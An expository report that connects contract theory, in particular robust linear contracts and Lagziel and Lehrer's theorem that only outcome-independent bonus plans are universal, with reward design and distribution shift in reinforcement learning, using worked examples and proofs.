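# Robust contracts, outcome-independent pay and reward design under distribution shift

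## Contracts, reward functions and unknown environments

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party can use payments to steer the work of another whose effort it cannot observe. In reinforcement learning, which trains computer programs by trial and error, a designer similarly writes a rule that scores what the program does, and training adjusts the program towards higher scores. In both cases the designer has to set the rule in advance, and it may then apply in circumstances the designer did not foresee.

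A shop owner who is opening branches in many towns she knows little about must offer every salesperson the same terms, and she must decide whether pay should depend on sales at all. In some towns sales may depend almost entirely on effort, in others customers may come in regardless, and a salesperson may find ways of selling that she has never thought of. Economists have proved two theorems that give different but compatible answers, because they use different criteria for a good payment rule and rest on different assumptions about the world. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2015) shows that the only bonus plan optimal in every market ignores results. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) shows that paying a fixed share of output gives the best guarantee against actions the employer does not know about.

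### Hidden effort and pay for results

The shop owner, who sets the payment, is the *principal*, and the salesperson, who acts under it, is the *agent*. The agent chooses an action, such as waiting behind the counter or going out to call on customers, and puts in the time and effort it requires. The action is *hidden* from the principal, who sees only an *outcome*, here the week's sales, which also depends on luck. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* gives the example of a consultant who may find a solution without trying, or work hard and fail because the problem was too difficult. A *contract* is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the payment for each outcome.

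Suppose each branch has either a good week, with sales of $1,000, or a bad week, with none. The law requires the owner to pay a base salary either way, so we count only what she pays on top of it. This extra pay can't be negative. That is an instance of *limited liability*, the rule that the agent never receives less than a fixed minimum, usually zero. A *linear contract* pays a fixed fraction of output, w(y) = αy, where y is output and α is the agent's share. With α = 1/2, the salesperson gets an extra $500 after a good week and nothing extra after a bad one. The base salary alone is an *outcome-independent* payment, one that the agent's own results cannot change.

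In a quiet town, waiting takes no effort and brings a good week with probability 0.3. Calling on customers takes effort equivalent to $250 and raises the probability to 0.8. Both parties care only about expected amounts. Under the half commission, calling is worth 0.8 × 500 − 250 = $150 to the salesperson, and waiting is also worth 0.3 × 500 = $150. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, follow the usual convention that an agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so the salesperson calls on customers and the owner keeps half of the expected $800, which is $400. Under the bare salary, the salesperson waits and the owner keeps all of the expected $300.

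No contract does better than the half commission in this town. Calling adds 0.5 to the chance of a good week and costs $250, so pay must be at least $500 higher after a good week than after a bad one. The cheapest contract that does this pays $500 after a good week and nothing after a bad one. The best contract is linear here because there are only two outcomes. With more outcomes, it usually isn't. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions and three outcomes in which the best contract pays for only one outcome and earns the principal 3.5, while the best linear contract earns 3.

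A contract tuned this finely can fail because of a small error. If calling on customers really costs $260, it is worth $140 to the salesperson, while waiting is worth $150. The salesperson therefore stays behind the counter, and the owner's expected takings fall from $400 to $150. A 4 per cent error in the estimated cost has reduced her payoff by more than 60 per cent. A commission of 52 per cent would have kept the salesperson working and left her $384, and paying slightly more in this way is often enough to deal with small errors. It is much less clear what to do about a town that differs in kind from the quiet one.

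### Four meanings of "works in unknown environments"

An *environment* is everything that determines which actions are possible and what they lead to. The second environment is a busy town, where a good week comes with probability 0.9 whatever the salesperson does, so nobody there would put $250 worth of effort into calls. Under the half commission, the owner gives away $450 of the $900 and gains nothing in return, while under the bare salary she keeps all $900.

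| Owner's expected takings | Quiet town | Busy town |
|---|---|---|
| Half commission | $400 | $450 |
| Bare salary | $300 | $900 |
| Best contract for that town | $400 | $900 |

There are at least four ways to ask which of the two contracts works better when the owner does not know the town.

She might insist that the contract be *exactly optimal in each environment*. The commission meets this standard only in the quiet town, and the salary only in the busy town. No contract meets it in both, because the optimal payment after a good week is $500 in the quiet town and nothing in the busy town. A *universal plan* is a single plan that makes the principal's best result an equilibrium (a state in which no agent gains by changing its own action) in every environment, and is therefore a demanding requirement. One exists in Lagziel and Lehrer's model because the firms there bear no cost of effort.

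She might instead consider the *worst-case guarantee*, the lowest expected payoff a contract gives her across all the environments she considers possible. This guarantee is $400 for the commission and $300 for the salary.

*Regret* is the gap between what a contract earns the principal in an environment and what the best contract for that environment would have earned. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (2024) applies this measure to a principal who does not know the agent's costs. The commission's regret is zero in the quiet town and $450 in the busy one. The salary's regret is $100 in the quiet town and zero in the busy one. A principal who wants the smallest worst-case regret therefore pays the salary.

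The last approach is Bayesian: give each environment a probability, called a prior, and maximise the average.

| Criterion | Half commission | Bare salary | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal in both towns | no | no | neither |
| Worst-case guarantee | $400 | $300 | commission |
| Worst-case regret | $450 | $100 | salary |
| Average, towns equally likely | $425 | $600 | salary |
| Average, nine towns in ten quiet | $405 | $360 | commission |

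An owner who goes by the average will prefer the commission only if she thinks the chance of a quiet town is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. The Bayesian answer therefore depends on a probability that she may have no good way of choosing.

The worst-case answer has its own weakness, because it depends on the list of towns. If the list includes a third town, identical to the quiet one except that calling costs $260, the commission guarantees only $150 while the salary still guarantees $300, so the salary now ranks higher. The principal can't solve this by allowing for every conceivable town. Carroll (2018) points out in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* that with no assumptions at all, nothing can be guaranteed, since the agent might be unable to produce anything. Every worst-case result therefore starts from something the principal does know, and it is worth checking what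 that is before relying on the result.

Several of these criteria also lead to quite different contracts in Pavan's *Robust Contract Design*, a set of lecture slides on procurement and regulation, so the disagreement is not an artefact of invented numbers. In his procurement problem, a continuum of contracts ties for the best worst-case guarantee. If the buyer instead wants to secure the largest possible fraction of the efficient surplus, and the supplier's costs are linear, the best contract pays the supplier a constant share of the buyer's value. A regulator who counts only consumers' gains and minimises worst-case regret should cap the price at half of the most that any consumer would pay. Carroll advises that "the right choice of criterion is whichever one expresses useful insights", which is sensible for a theorist comparing models but less helpful to someone who has to choose one contract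 to sign.

### Reward functions and policies

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for the same sort of problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a maze. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the mouse, the walls and the cheese are. The *actions* are the moves open to the mouse. The *transition function* gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. For instance, a step into a wall leaves the mouse where it was. A *policy* is a rule for how the agent, here the mouse, acts in each situation, and it is what training changes.

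The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, say 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the total reward collected over an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that finds the cheese on its first move earns a return of 1. If it takes five moves, the return is 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and if it takes ten, the return is about 0.39. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

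Often the designer cannot measure the *true reward*, which is what she wants maximised, so she trains with a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in. If a sensor could detect the mouse in the top-left corner but could not detect cheese, and the cheese was usually there, she might reward the mouse for reaching the corner. Similarly, the shop owner pays for sales although she cares about profit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a related problem, in which training rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, but the mouse still learns to run to the corner because the cheese was nearly always there.

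The criteria from the two towns also apply to choosing which mazes to train on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches three training methods to three old rules for deciding under ignorance. Drawing mazes at random corresponds to Laplace's principle of treating all cases as equally likely. Training on the mazes where the mouse scores lowest corresponds to Wald's worst-case rule, but those are the mazes with the cheese walled in, where every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn. Savage's regret rule avoids this because even a perfect policy would score zero in an impossible maze, so the regret there is zero.

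Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the choice between maximising average return and minimising worst-case regret matters. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well settle on that policy, and the mouse will then fail in most mazes if it is moved to a set where the cheese is usually elsewhere. A policy within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret cannot fail in this way, whatever mix of the same mazes it later meets. The proof assumes that the designer can train in the rare mazes and that the reward is right when she does, which is a strong assumption if the reward is a proxy. It also concerns the choice of a policy under a given reward, whereas the shop owner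 is choosing the payment rule.

### Kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. The term covers several kinds of change that require different remedies.

In the mildest case, the agent meets *new situations* under the old rules. The cheese is no longer in the corner, but walls still block the agent and it can make the same moves. The only change is how often each maze appears.

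With *changed dynamics*, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. *Contextual Intelligence: The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) describes the standard model, in which the states and actions stay fixed while a background variable, the context, alters the transition function, the rewards and the starting states. The context might be the weight of a robot's load. In the paper's toy example, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if the two differ. If both contexts are equally likely, an agent that cannot see the context does no better than chance, however long it trains. The shop owner has the same kind of problem, since she would write two contracts if she could tell a quiet town from a busy one.

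An agent may also have to use *newly available actions*. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out a formal version of this problem, in which an agent trains with one set of actions and then has to work with others it has never used, helped by recordings of what each one does. The problem now arises in practice for language models that call outside software tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested such models with renamed tools, with a single new tool that replaced a chain of old ones, and with a tool that kept its name and interface but multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.5. They class all of these as changes to the action space, though the last is just as much a change of dynamics.

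Contract theorists similarly distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. In Carroll's model, the principal does not know everything the agent can do. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) concerns a principal who does not know how effort translates into results. A guarantee that holds under one kind of uncertainty may not hold under the other.

Real deployments tend to mix different kinds of distribution shift. Developers usually train language-model agents on what *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) calls "a narrow slice of tasks" and then release them into a much wider world. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small open model from 2024 and five text-based environments. Training on a simulated web shop raised the model's score there from 28.6 to 86.5, but raised its scores in the other four environments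 by fewer than 5 points on average. Training on a grid world raised the grid-world score from 67.0 to 88.8 and cut the web-shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The environments differ in background knowledge, in what the model observes and in what it can do, so the averages alone cannot show which difference caused the poor transfer. Because each environment also kept its own reward function, the experiment shows how badly a policy can transfer to a new environment, but not how well a reward function would.

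### Reward as payment

The two vocabularies line up closely enough to suggest that theorems about one might hold for the other.

| Contract theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Principal | Designer |
| Agent | Trained system |
| Contract | Reward function |
| Payment | Reward |
| Outcome | What the reward function scores |
| Environment | Transition function, starting states and available actions |

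If contracts and reward functions are similar enough, a proof that no results-based bonus plan is optimal in every market should have a counterpart for reward functions that must work in every environment. So should a proof that a fixed share of output gives the best guarantee. This is still a hypothesis, and one reason to doubt it is that a salesperson wants the commission, whereas a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust a policy that may not want anything.

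Designing a reward function also differs from paying for an AI system's services. Dütting and colleagues imagine a brand that hires a marketing agent built on a language model and pays by audience engagement rather than by the amount of text produced. This is an ordinary contract for money, and contract theory applies to it directly if whoever controls the system responds to the payment. The reward function used to train the system is a separate rule, which its developer may have written long before the brand hired the agent.

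## The bonus-plan theorem: an investor and two firms

An investor has money with two investment firms and is about to place more with them. She cannot see what the firms buy, only what each one earned at the end of the year. She must decide in advance how those earnings will determine who manages the new money. Alongside their theorem about plans for every market, Lagziel and Lehrer proved the more encouraging result that an investor who knows enough about her own market can write a plan under which each firm does best by buying the asset with the highest expected return.

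Unlike the shop owner's salesperson, the firms lose nothing by exerting effort, so only the plan can give them a reason to buy the wrong asset.

### Winner takes all

Suppose the market contains two bonds. Bond 1 pays 5 per cent for certain. Bond 2 pays 5.1 per cent with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so its expected return is 0.6 × 5.1 = 3.06 per cent (the drafts of the paper misprint this as 3.006). The investor knows about neither bond and sets up the simplest contest, in which the firm that earns more gets all the new money and the firms split it equally if they earn the same.

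A firm that holds bond 2 while its rival holds bond 1 finishes a tenth of a percentage point ahead 60 per cent of the time and five points behind the rest of the time. It gets the same whether it loses by five points or by a tenth of a point, so the size of the possible loss doesn't deter it from holding bond 2.

The firms may also care about what they earn on the money they already manage. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they give to this. A firm's payoff is then

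λ × (expected year-end value of a dollar invested) + (1 − λ) × (expected share of the new money).

Two firms that both hold bond 2 hold the same bond, so they always tie. A firm with bond 2 against a rival with bond 1 gets 1.0306λ + 0.6(1 − λ), which is 0.6 + 0.4306λ. The other three cases work the same way:

| | Rival holds bond 1 | Rival holds bond 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds bond 1** | 0.5 + 0.55λ | 0.4 + 0.65λ |
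| **Firm holds bond 2** | 0.6 + 0.4306λ | 0.5 + 0.5306λ |

Whatever its rival holds, a firm that switches from bond 1 to bond 2 raises its expected share of new money by 0.1 and lowers the expected value of a dollar invested by 0.0194. The switch raises the firm's payoff when 0.1(1 − λ) > 0.0194λ, which means λ is below about 0.84. With λ = 0.5, each firm gets 0.775 if both hold bond 1 and about 0.765 if both hold bond 2. Both would prefer the first arrangement, but either could raise its own payoff to 0.815 by moving to bond 2 alone. So both end up in bond 2, and the investor expects a return of 3.06 per cent instead of 5.

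In their 2015 preprint, Lagziel and Lehrer put two of the earnings figures in the wrong cells and concluded that bond 2 is the better choice at every weight below 1. *Reward Schemes* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2015) corrected the table a few months later and added the condition on λ. The example still holds, since a firm would have to put about 84 per cent of the weight on its own earnings before bond 1 became attractive.

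The revised draft also lets firms split their money between the bonds, a case the table leaves out. A firm that holds even slightly less of bond 1 than its rival finishes ahead whenever bond 2 pays. If both firms hold the same amount of bond 1, either can therefore gain by holding slightly less, until neither holds any. Two firms cannot settle on different mixtures either, because the one with less of bond 1 could move halfway towards its rival's mixture and earn more without changing its chance of winning. For λ below 1/1.194, the only equilibrium has both firms entirely in bond 2. For λ between that value and 1, there is no equilibrium. A firm would then rather hold bond 1 than tie in bond 2, but once both hold bond 1, each can gain by holding slightly less of it.

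Lagziel and Lehrer connect the example with *herding*, the tendency of fund managers to copy one another to protect their reputations. When bond 2 fails, both firms fail, so neither falls behind the other. Lagziel and Lehrer attribute the problem to the investor's use of a ranking, which shows which firm came first but not by how much.

### What counts as a bonus plan

The general model has k firms and a finite set of assets. Each asset's result is a random variable with a finite mean, and the results of different assets can depend on one another in any way. Every firm can buy any asset or mixture of assets. The firms know the probabilities, while the investor sees only the firms' results r₁, …, rₖ at the end of a single period.

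A *bonus plan* divides the new money among the firms based on those results. Firm i gets the share fᵢ(r₁, …, rₖ), where each share is between 0 and 1 and the shares sum to 1. From here on λ is zero, so each firm cares only about its expected share, and one firm can gain only if another loses.

The later argument relies heavily on these limits on payment. Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *Reward Schemes*, justify them by how the investment industry operates. Most investment firms earn a percentage of whatever they manage, so a single investor has little room to negotiate their fees, but she can always move her money. The plan could also divide a fixed pot of bonuses. Either way, each firm's payment has an upper limit as well as the lower limit set by limited liability, and the investor never promises money she does not have.

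### A linear plan for a known market

The contest went wrong because margins did not count, and the remedy is to make them count in proportion. Suppose the investor knows a number M such that no result can be above M or below −M. The *linear plan* is

fᵢ = 1/k + (rᵢ − average result of the other firms) / (2Mk).

Every firm starts with the same basic share, 1/k, and gains or loses according to how far it beats or trails the others. The gap between a firm's result and the others' average cannot exceed 2M in either direction, so the adjustment lies between −1/k and 1/k and no share falls below zero or rises above 2/k. The adjustments cancel out across the firms, so the shares sum to 1. (If some result does turn out to exceed M, everyone gets 1/k.)

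This works because, in the expected value of the formula, a firm's share depends on its own holdings only through their expected result, and a higher expected result always means a higher expected share. This holds whatever the other firms own, however risky the assets are, and whether or not they tend to rise and fall together. Buying the asset with the highest expected result is therefore a *dominant* choice, meaning it is best for the firm whatever its rivals do. If a single asset has the highest expected result, the only equilibrium is for every firm to hold it.

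In the two-bond example, results are profits in percentage points, and M is set at 5.1. With two firms, the plan gives firm 1 a share of 1/2 + (r₁ − r₂)/20.4. If firm 1 holds bond 1 and its rival holds bond 2, then in the more likely case firm 1 trails by 0.1 points and gets 49.5 per cent of the new money. In the other case it leads by 5 points and gets 74.5 per cent. Its average share is 59.5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the contest.

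The strength of the incentive depends on M. If the investor sets M to allow for results of up to 100 per cent, the firm with bond 1 expects only 50.5 per cent. In the version that Lagziel and Lehrer work out, which uses gross returns (1.05 for a 5 per cent profit) and sets M at 2, it expects 50.24 per cent. Even the smallest advantage is enough in a model where choosing well takes no effort, but it would be much less reassuring if finding the better bond took a month of research. Lagziel and Lehrer acknowledge that paying a share of output is well known to lead to the best choice when choosing well takes no effort and the firm cares only about expected payment. They add the comparison with the other firms, so the investor doesn't have to pick an outside benchmark such as a stock index. Carroll's linear contract involves no such comparison.

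Proportionality is necessary as well as sufficient if the investor wants dominant choices. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that if a plan makes the best asset a dominant choice in every market whose results stay within M, then each firm's share must be a straight-line function of its own result, for any fixed results of the others. The proof compares a sure result with a gamble between a lower result and a higher one. The firm must prefer the gamble if its mean is slightly above the sure result and reject it if its mean is slightly below. Since this holds however small the difference is, a sure result equal to the gamble's mean must earn the same share as the gamble earns on average. This can be true for every such gamble only if the function is a straight line.

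### Results without a known bound

For assets with no highest possible result, no M fits the linear plan. The later drafts deal with this by *truncation*. The investor picks a cut-off M, counts any result above M as M and any result below −M as −M, and applies the linear formula to the truncated results.

In a market with finitely many assets, all with finite means, a high enough cut-off M prevents truncation from reversing the ranking of two assets. A lower cut-off could reverse it if the better asset owes its high mean to rare, enormous gains. The proof must cover a firm that puts only a small fraction α of its money into worse assets, since that firm gives up very little and even a small distortion might make up for the loss. Let ε be a positive number smaller than the gap between the best mean and the next best. Moving the fraction α back into the best asset raises the firm's expected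 result by more than αε. For a high enough M, truncation reduces this gain by less than αε, because the effect of truncation shrinks with α. The move therefore still raises the expected truncated result, and the same M works for all mixtures of the assets.

The details of truncation are easy to get wrong. The preprint's version applied the linear formula first and then gave 1/k to any firm whose share came out below 0 or above 2/k. With three firms and results of 3M, 0 and 0, the formula gives the first firm 5/6, which the rule cuts to 1/3, and gives the others 1/12 each. The shares add up to 1/2, so half the investor's money is not allocated. Truncating the differences between firms' results, instead of the results themselves, keeps the total at 1 but can leave the firms with no stable choice of portfolio. Lagziel and Lehrer show this with a market of two equally good assets, one that always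 yields zero and one that has rare and ever larger gains and losses. Whatever mixture a rival holds, a firm can beat it on average by holding slightly more or less of the volatile asset.

The linear plan also extends to an investor who dislikes risk. In the March 2016 draft, she applies her utility function, which converts money into how much she values it, to each firm's result, then applies the linear formula to the resulting values. The firms then choose the mixture she would have chosen, provided her utility is bounded above and below and she has a single best mixture. The plan can also work when the firms are somewhat risk-averse, if the investor's preferred outcome only has to be one of the equilibria. When all the firms hold the same portfolio, each receives exactly 1/k whatever happens, so a firm that departs from the others takes on risk and gains nothing on average.

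### Why no plan works in every market

All of these plans contain a number, M, that the investor has to set. Lagziel and Lehrer suggest using the highest result of previous years, which is reasonable as long as the future market resembles the past one.

Suppose the investor has set M = 5.1 and truncates larger results, and then two new assets replace the bonds. One is a venture that returns 600 per cent with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 6 per cent. The other pays 5 per cent when the venture fails and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 4.95 per cent. The investor cares only about expected earnings and so wants both firms in the venture, where each would get half of the new money. But if one firm moves to the steadier asset, it will lead by 5 points 99 per cent of the time and trail by 5.1 points otherwise, because the plan truncates its rival's 600 per cent to 5.1. Its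 expected share rises to 74 per cent.

She could raise M to 600, and then the plan would work in this market. It would still fail in a market where the venture returned 60,000 per cent with probability 0.0001, and for any higher M there is a more extreme venture that would make it fail again. Each increase in M also flattens the plan. A straight line that must stay between 0 and 1 however large the result becomes has to be flat, so a plan that makes the best asset a dominant choice in every market must be flat. The universality theorem reaches the same conclusion from a weaker requirement.

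A plan is universal if, for each finite set of assets, there is at least one equilibrium in which all the firms' holdings have the highest expected return available. Worse equilibria may also exist. A constant plan is universal because nothing a firm does affects its share, so no firm can gain by leaving the best asset. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that with two firms, only constant plans are universal.

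Let x and y be any two possible results, with x smaller than y, and let f₁(x, y) be firm 1's share when firm 1 gets x and firm 2 gets y. The proof uses two specially constructed markets.

**First market.** One asset always yields y and the other always yields x. The first is better, so a universal plan must make it an equilibrium for both firms to hold it. Neither firm can then gain by dropping to x, which gives two inequalities:

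f₁(y, y) ≥ f₁(x, y) and f₂(y, y) ≥ f₂(y, x).

**Second market.** This is the venture and its steadier rival in general form, with z standing for the huge gain:

| Probability | Asset A | Asset B |
|---|---|---|
| p | x | y |
| 1 − p | z | x |

For any p below 1, a large enough z gives asset A the higher mean. (It has to exceed x + p(y − x)/(1 − p).) So both firms holding A must be an equilibrium, and firm 1 must not gain by switching to B:

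p[f₁(x, x) − f₁(y, x)] + (1 − p)[f₁(z, z) − f₁(x, z)] ≥ 0.

The second bracket can be no larger than 1, because shares lie between 0 and 1. It follows that f₁(y, x) exceeds f₁(x, x) by at most (1 − p)/p. This must be true for every p below 1, and (1 − p)/p approaches zero as p approaches 1, so there can be no excess at all. The same reasoning applies to firm 2, which gives two more inequalities:

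f₁(x, x) ≥ f₁(y, x) and f₂(x, x) ≥ f₂(x, y).

The impossibility arises because the rare event matters to the investor in proportion to z, which can be arbitrarily large, while the firm never has more at stake than its whole share of the money. So if the plan offers any reward for beating a rival in the ordinary case, there is some market in which that reward outweighs everything the firm could lose in the rare case.

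Each side of the four inequalities adds up to 2. The left-hand sides are the two firms' shares at (x, x) and (y, y), the right-hand sides are their shares at (x, y) and (y, x), and the two shares sum to 1 in each case. Since the totals are equal, all four inequalities must be equalities. For firm 1 this gives f₁(y, y) = f₁(x, y) and f₁(x, x) = f₁(y, x). For firm 2 it gives f₂(x, x) = f₂(x, y), and since firm 1 receives whatever firm 2 does not, f₁(x, x) = f₁(x, y) as well. So firm 1 gets the same share in all four cases. Since x and y were arbitrary, it gets the same share whatever the results are.

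The constant need not be one half. A plan that always gives 70 per cent to firm 1 and 30 per cent to firm 2 is also universal. The theorem assumes that the investor cares only about expected earnings and rules nothing out about the market, including the size of the stakes and how the assets move together.

### Three or more firms

The theorem as it stands is false for three firms. One counterexample is a plan that gives each firm a third of the bonus whenever at least two results are equal, and gives the whole bonus to the top firm when all three differ. This plan is not constant, but it is universal. If all three firms hold the best asset and one switches to another, the other two still have equal results, so the firm that switched still gets a third. Holding the best asset together is therefore an equilibrium in every market. The plan is of no use to the investor, though, because all three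 firms holding the worst asset is an equilibrium for the same reason.

Lagziel and Lehrer call a plan *strongly universal* if, in every market, every combination of holdings that gives the investor the highest expected return is an equilibrium. The more obvious repair, requiring every equilibrium to be good for the investor, would rule out constant plans, because under a constant plan every combination of holdings is an equilibrium, including the worst ones.

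The difference appears when several assets tie for the highest mean return. Suppose three assets pay 4, 5 and 6 per cent in a random order, so each has a mean of 5. If each firm holds a different one, the investor could not do better, and each firm comes top a third of the time. Now suppose a fourth asset pays 7 per cent with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for a mean of 4.2. A firm that switches to it comes top 60 per cent of the time, so the plan from the counterexample fails the stronger test.

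For strongly universal plans, the theorem is that a firm's share cannot depend on its own result. The proof again uses two constructions, one to show that a higher result cannot lower the firm's share and another to show that it cannot raise it. For the first, suppose that for some list of all the firms' results, one firm would get more if its own result were lower. Each firm is given its own independent asset, all with the same probabilities, chosen so that the listed results sometimes come up together. Another asset copies that firm's asset except when exactly that list comes up, when it pays the lower result. The new asset has a lower mean, yet the firm gains by switching to it. So the original holdings, which were as good as possible for the investor, were not an equilibrium, and the plan is not strongly universal.

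Now suppose the firm would get more if its result on the list were higher. The construction is the same, except that each firm's asset also has a small chance of an enormous gain. The extra asset pays our firm the higher result when the list comes up, and a very low result whenever any of the original assets makes its enormous gain. As in the two-firm proof, the firm risks at most its share of the money in a rare event, while the investor's loss can be made as large as we like. So the firm switches to the extra asset, and the investor is worse off. Since the firm's share can neither fall nor rise with its own result, it does not depend on that result.

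This is weaker than saying that payments do not depend on results. The following plan for three firms satisfies the conclusion without being constant. Each firm starts with a third of the money. If firm 1 earns more than 5 per cent, a sixth of the money moves from firm 2 to firm 3. If firm 2 does, a sixth moves from firm 3 to firm 1, and if firm 3 does, a sixth moves from firm 1 to firm 2. The shares always sum to 1 and stay between 1/6 and 1/2. They depend on all three firms' results, but no firm can affect its own share, so the plan gives no firm a reason to choose one asset over another. Such a plan is impossible with two firms. Their shares must sum to 1, so if neither firm's share depends on its own result, neither result can affect either share.

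The abstract of *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* describes the only policy optimal in every market as independent of the firms' earnings. This is exactly true for two firms. For three or more, it is exactly true only if "optimal" means strongly universal and "independent" means independent of the firm's own earnings. In this report's terms, payment must be outcome-independent for each agent, though it may vary with what other agents do.

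### What the constant plan achieves

Lagziel and Lehrer expected firms with no stake in their results to serve the investor badly, since such firms would have no reason to do research, enter new markets or improve their trading, so they did not mean the theorem as advice to pay firms a fixed share. The constant plan qualifies as universal only because an indifferent firm has no reason to leave the best asset, though such a firm also has no reason to buy that asset in the first place.

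The later drafts make this explicit by tightening the definition of an optimal plan. In the preprint, a plan was optimal for a market if at least one equilibrium gave the investor the best expected return. In the drafts of September 2015 and March 2016, *every* equilibrium has to do so. The linear plan meets this stricter standard in the markets it was made for. A constant plan fails it in any market with even one inferior asset, because there is then also an equilibrium in which both firms hold that asset.

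Under the stricter definition, no plan is optimal in every market, whatever the number of firms. Suppose there were such a plan, in a market where one asset is certain to yield x and another is certain to yield a larger result, y. It must not be an equilibrium for every firm to hold the asset that yields x, so some firm must be able to raise its share by getting more than x while the others stay at x. But the second constructed market rules out that reward, and the same argument holds with more than two firms. The investor can have a plan that never gives a firm a reason to leave the best asset, or one that gives firms a reason to choose it in the markets she has allowed for, but no plan gives them a reason to choose it in every market.

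### From preprint to journal

The paper's emphasis changed between drafts. The May 2015 preprint had the failure of bonus plans in its title and the impossibility result in its abstract. By September the title was *Reward Schemes*, and the abstract reported only that an optimal scheme exists "under quite general conditions". The impossibility results remained as the third and fourth theorems, with full proofs. In the March 2016 draft, Lagziel and Lehrer kept them as the fifth and sixth theorems, after new results on risk-averse investors and on the necessity of a linear plan.

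*Reward schemes* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2018) appeared online in *Games and Economic Behavior* in November 2017 and in the January 2018 issue, according to its record. Its abstract again describes only the existence result. This doesn't settle whether the published article includes the universality theorem, because the theorem was in the text of both earlier drafts but not in their abstracts. Their next paper, *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2018), doesn't settle it either. Its introduction cites the article for showing that payments must be linear in realised returns to avoid distorting managers' investments, but doesn't mention universality. The March 2016 draft is the best source to cite for the theorem because it contains both the statement and the proof. The two-firm proof is short enough for a reader to check line by line.

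## Which assumptions force the constant payment

The theorem that only constant plans are universal relies on three assumptions together: payments have a ceiling but results do not, choosing well costs the firms nothing, and the plan has to be exactly right in every market. Competition between firms matters less than one might expect.

### One agent with a cap on pay

Suppose an investor hires a single fund manager, whose pay w(r) depends on the fund's result r and must lie between zero and a cap C. The manager cares only about expected pay and can choose any asset without effort. The investor wants a rule under which he never strictly prefers an asset with a lower mean. Lagziel and Lehrer do not discuss this case, but their comparison of a sure result with gambles of slightly higher and slightly lower mean applies to it directly. For any two results x and y, and any probability q, it gives

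w(qx + (1 − q)y) = qw(x) + (1 − q)w(y),

so w must be a straight line.

The cap limits how steep the line can be. If results lie between −M and M, pay can rise by at most C over a distance of 2M, so the slope is at most C/(2M). With a cap of $100,000 and results between −100 and 100 per cent, the manager gets at most $500 for each extra percentage point. If results can reach 10,000 per cent in either direction, he gets at most $5. If results have no limit, the slope must be zero.

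The constant payment therefore arises even without a rival firm. Rivals make the proof harder, because an equilibrium only requires each firm's choice to be best when the others also hold the best asset.

### Pay that grows with output

Without the cap, the line can slope upwards. In 1973 Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, studied fees that give the principal and the agent the same attitude to every risky payoff. If y is the payoff, f the agent's fee, U the principal's utility from what she keeps and G the agent's utility from the fee, the condition is

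U(y − f) = aG(f) + b, with a greater than zero.

An agent with such a fee always picks the action the principal most wants. Ross was mainly interested in parties who dislike risk. For them, a fee that is both aligned in this way and efficient must be linear, and it exists only for a limited family of utility functions. If both parties are risk-neutral, utility is just money, so y − f = af + b, and the fee is f = (y − b)/(1 + a). The agent gets a fixed fraction of output, adjusted by a constant, and any fraction between 0 and 1 works. A manager who gets 1 per cent of output chooses as well as one who gets half, provided choosing well takes no effort.

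Limited liability takes away some of this freedom. An investor in a fund that does not borrow can lose everything but no more, so results have a floor of −100 per cent. A payment proportional to r + 100 is then never negative and still ranks every asset correctly. If the fund can borrow so heavily that losses have no limit, any upward-sloping line eventually falls below zero, and only a flat one is left. The same reasoning covers the other combinations:

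| Limits on pay | Limits on results | Lines that rank every asset correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Any upward slope, or flat |
| Floor | Floor | Any upward slope, or flat |
| Floor | None | Flat only |
| Floor and cap | Floor only | Flat only |
| Floor and cap | Between −M and M | Slope from zero to C/2M |

Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, found a similar dependence on what the principal knows when effort is costly. In their model the agent sees a shock, such as an unavoidable delay on a building project, before deciding how hard to work. Output is effort plus the shock. The principal knows that shocks average zero and that none is worse than −s, and she wants the best worst-case guarantee. If shocks have no upper limit, that guarantee is the largest value of

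x − c(x) − s·c′(x),

where c(x) is the cost of effort x, and c′(x) is the slope of pay that induces it. The last term comes from limited liability. An agent who meets the worst shock must still get enough to cover his effort, so after an average shock he gets s times the slope on top of that.

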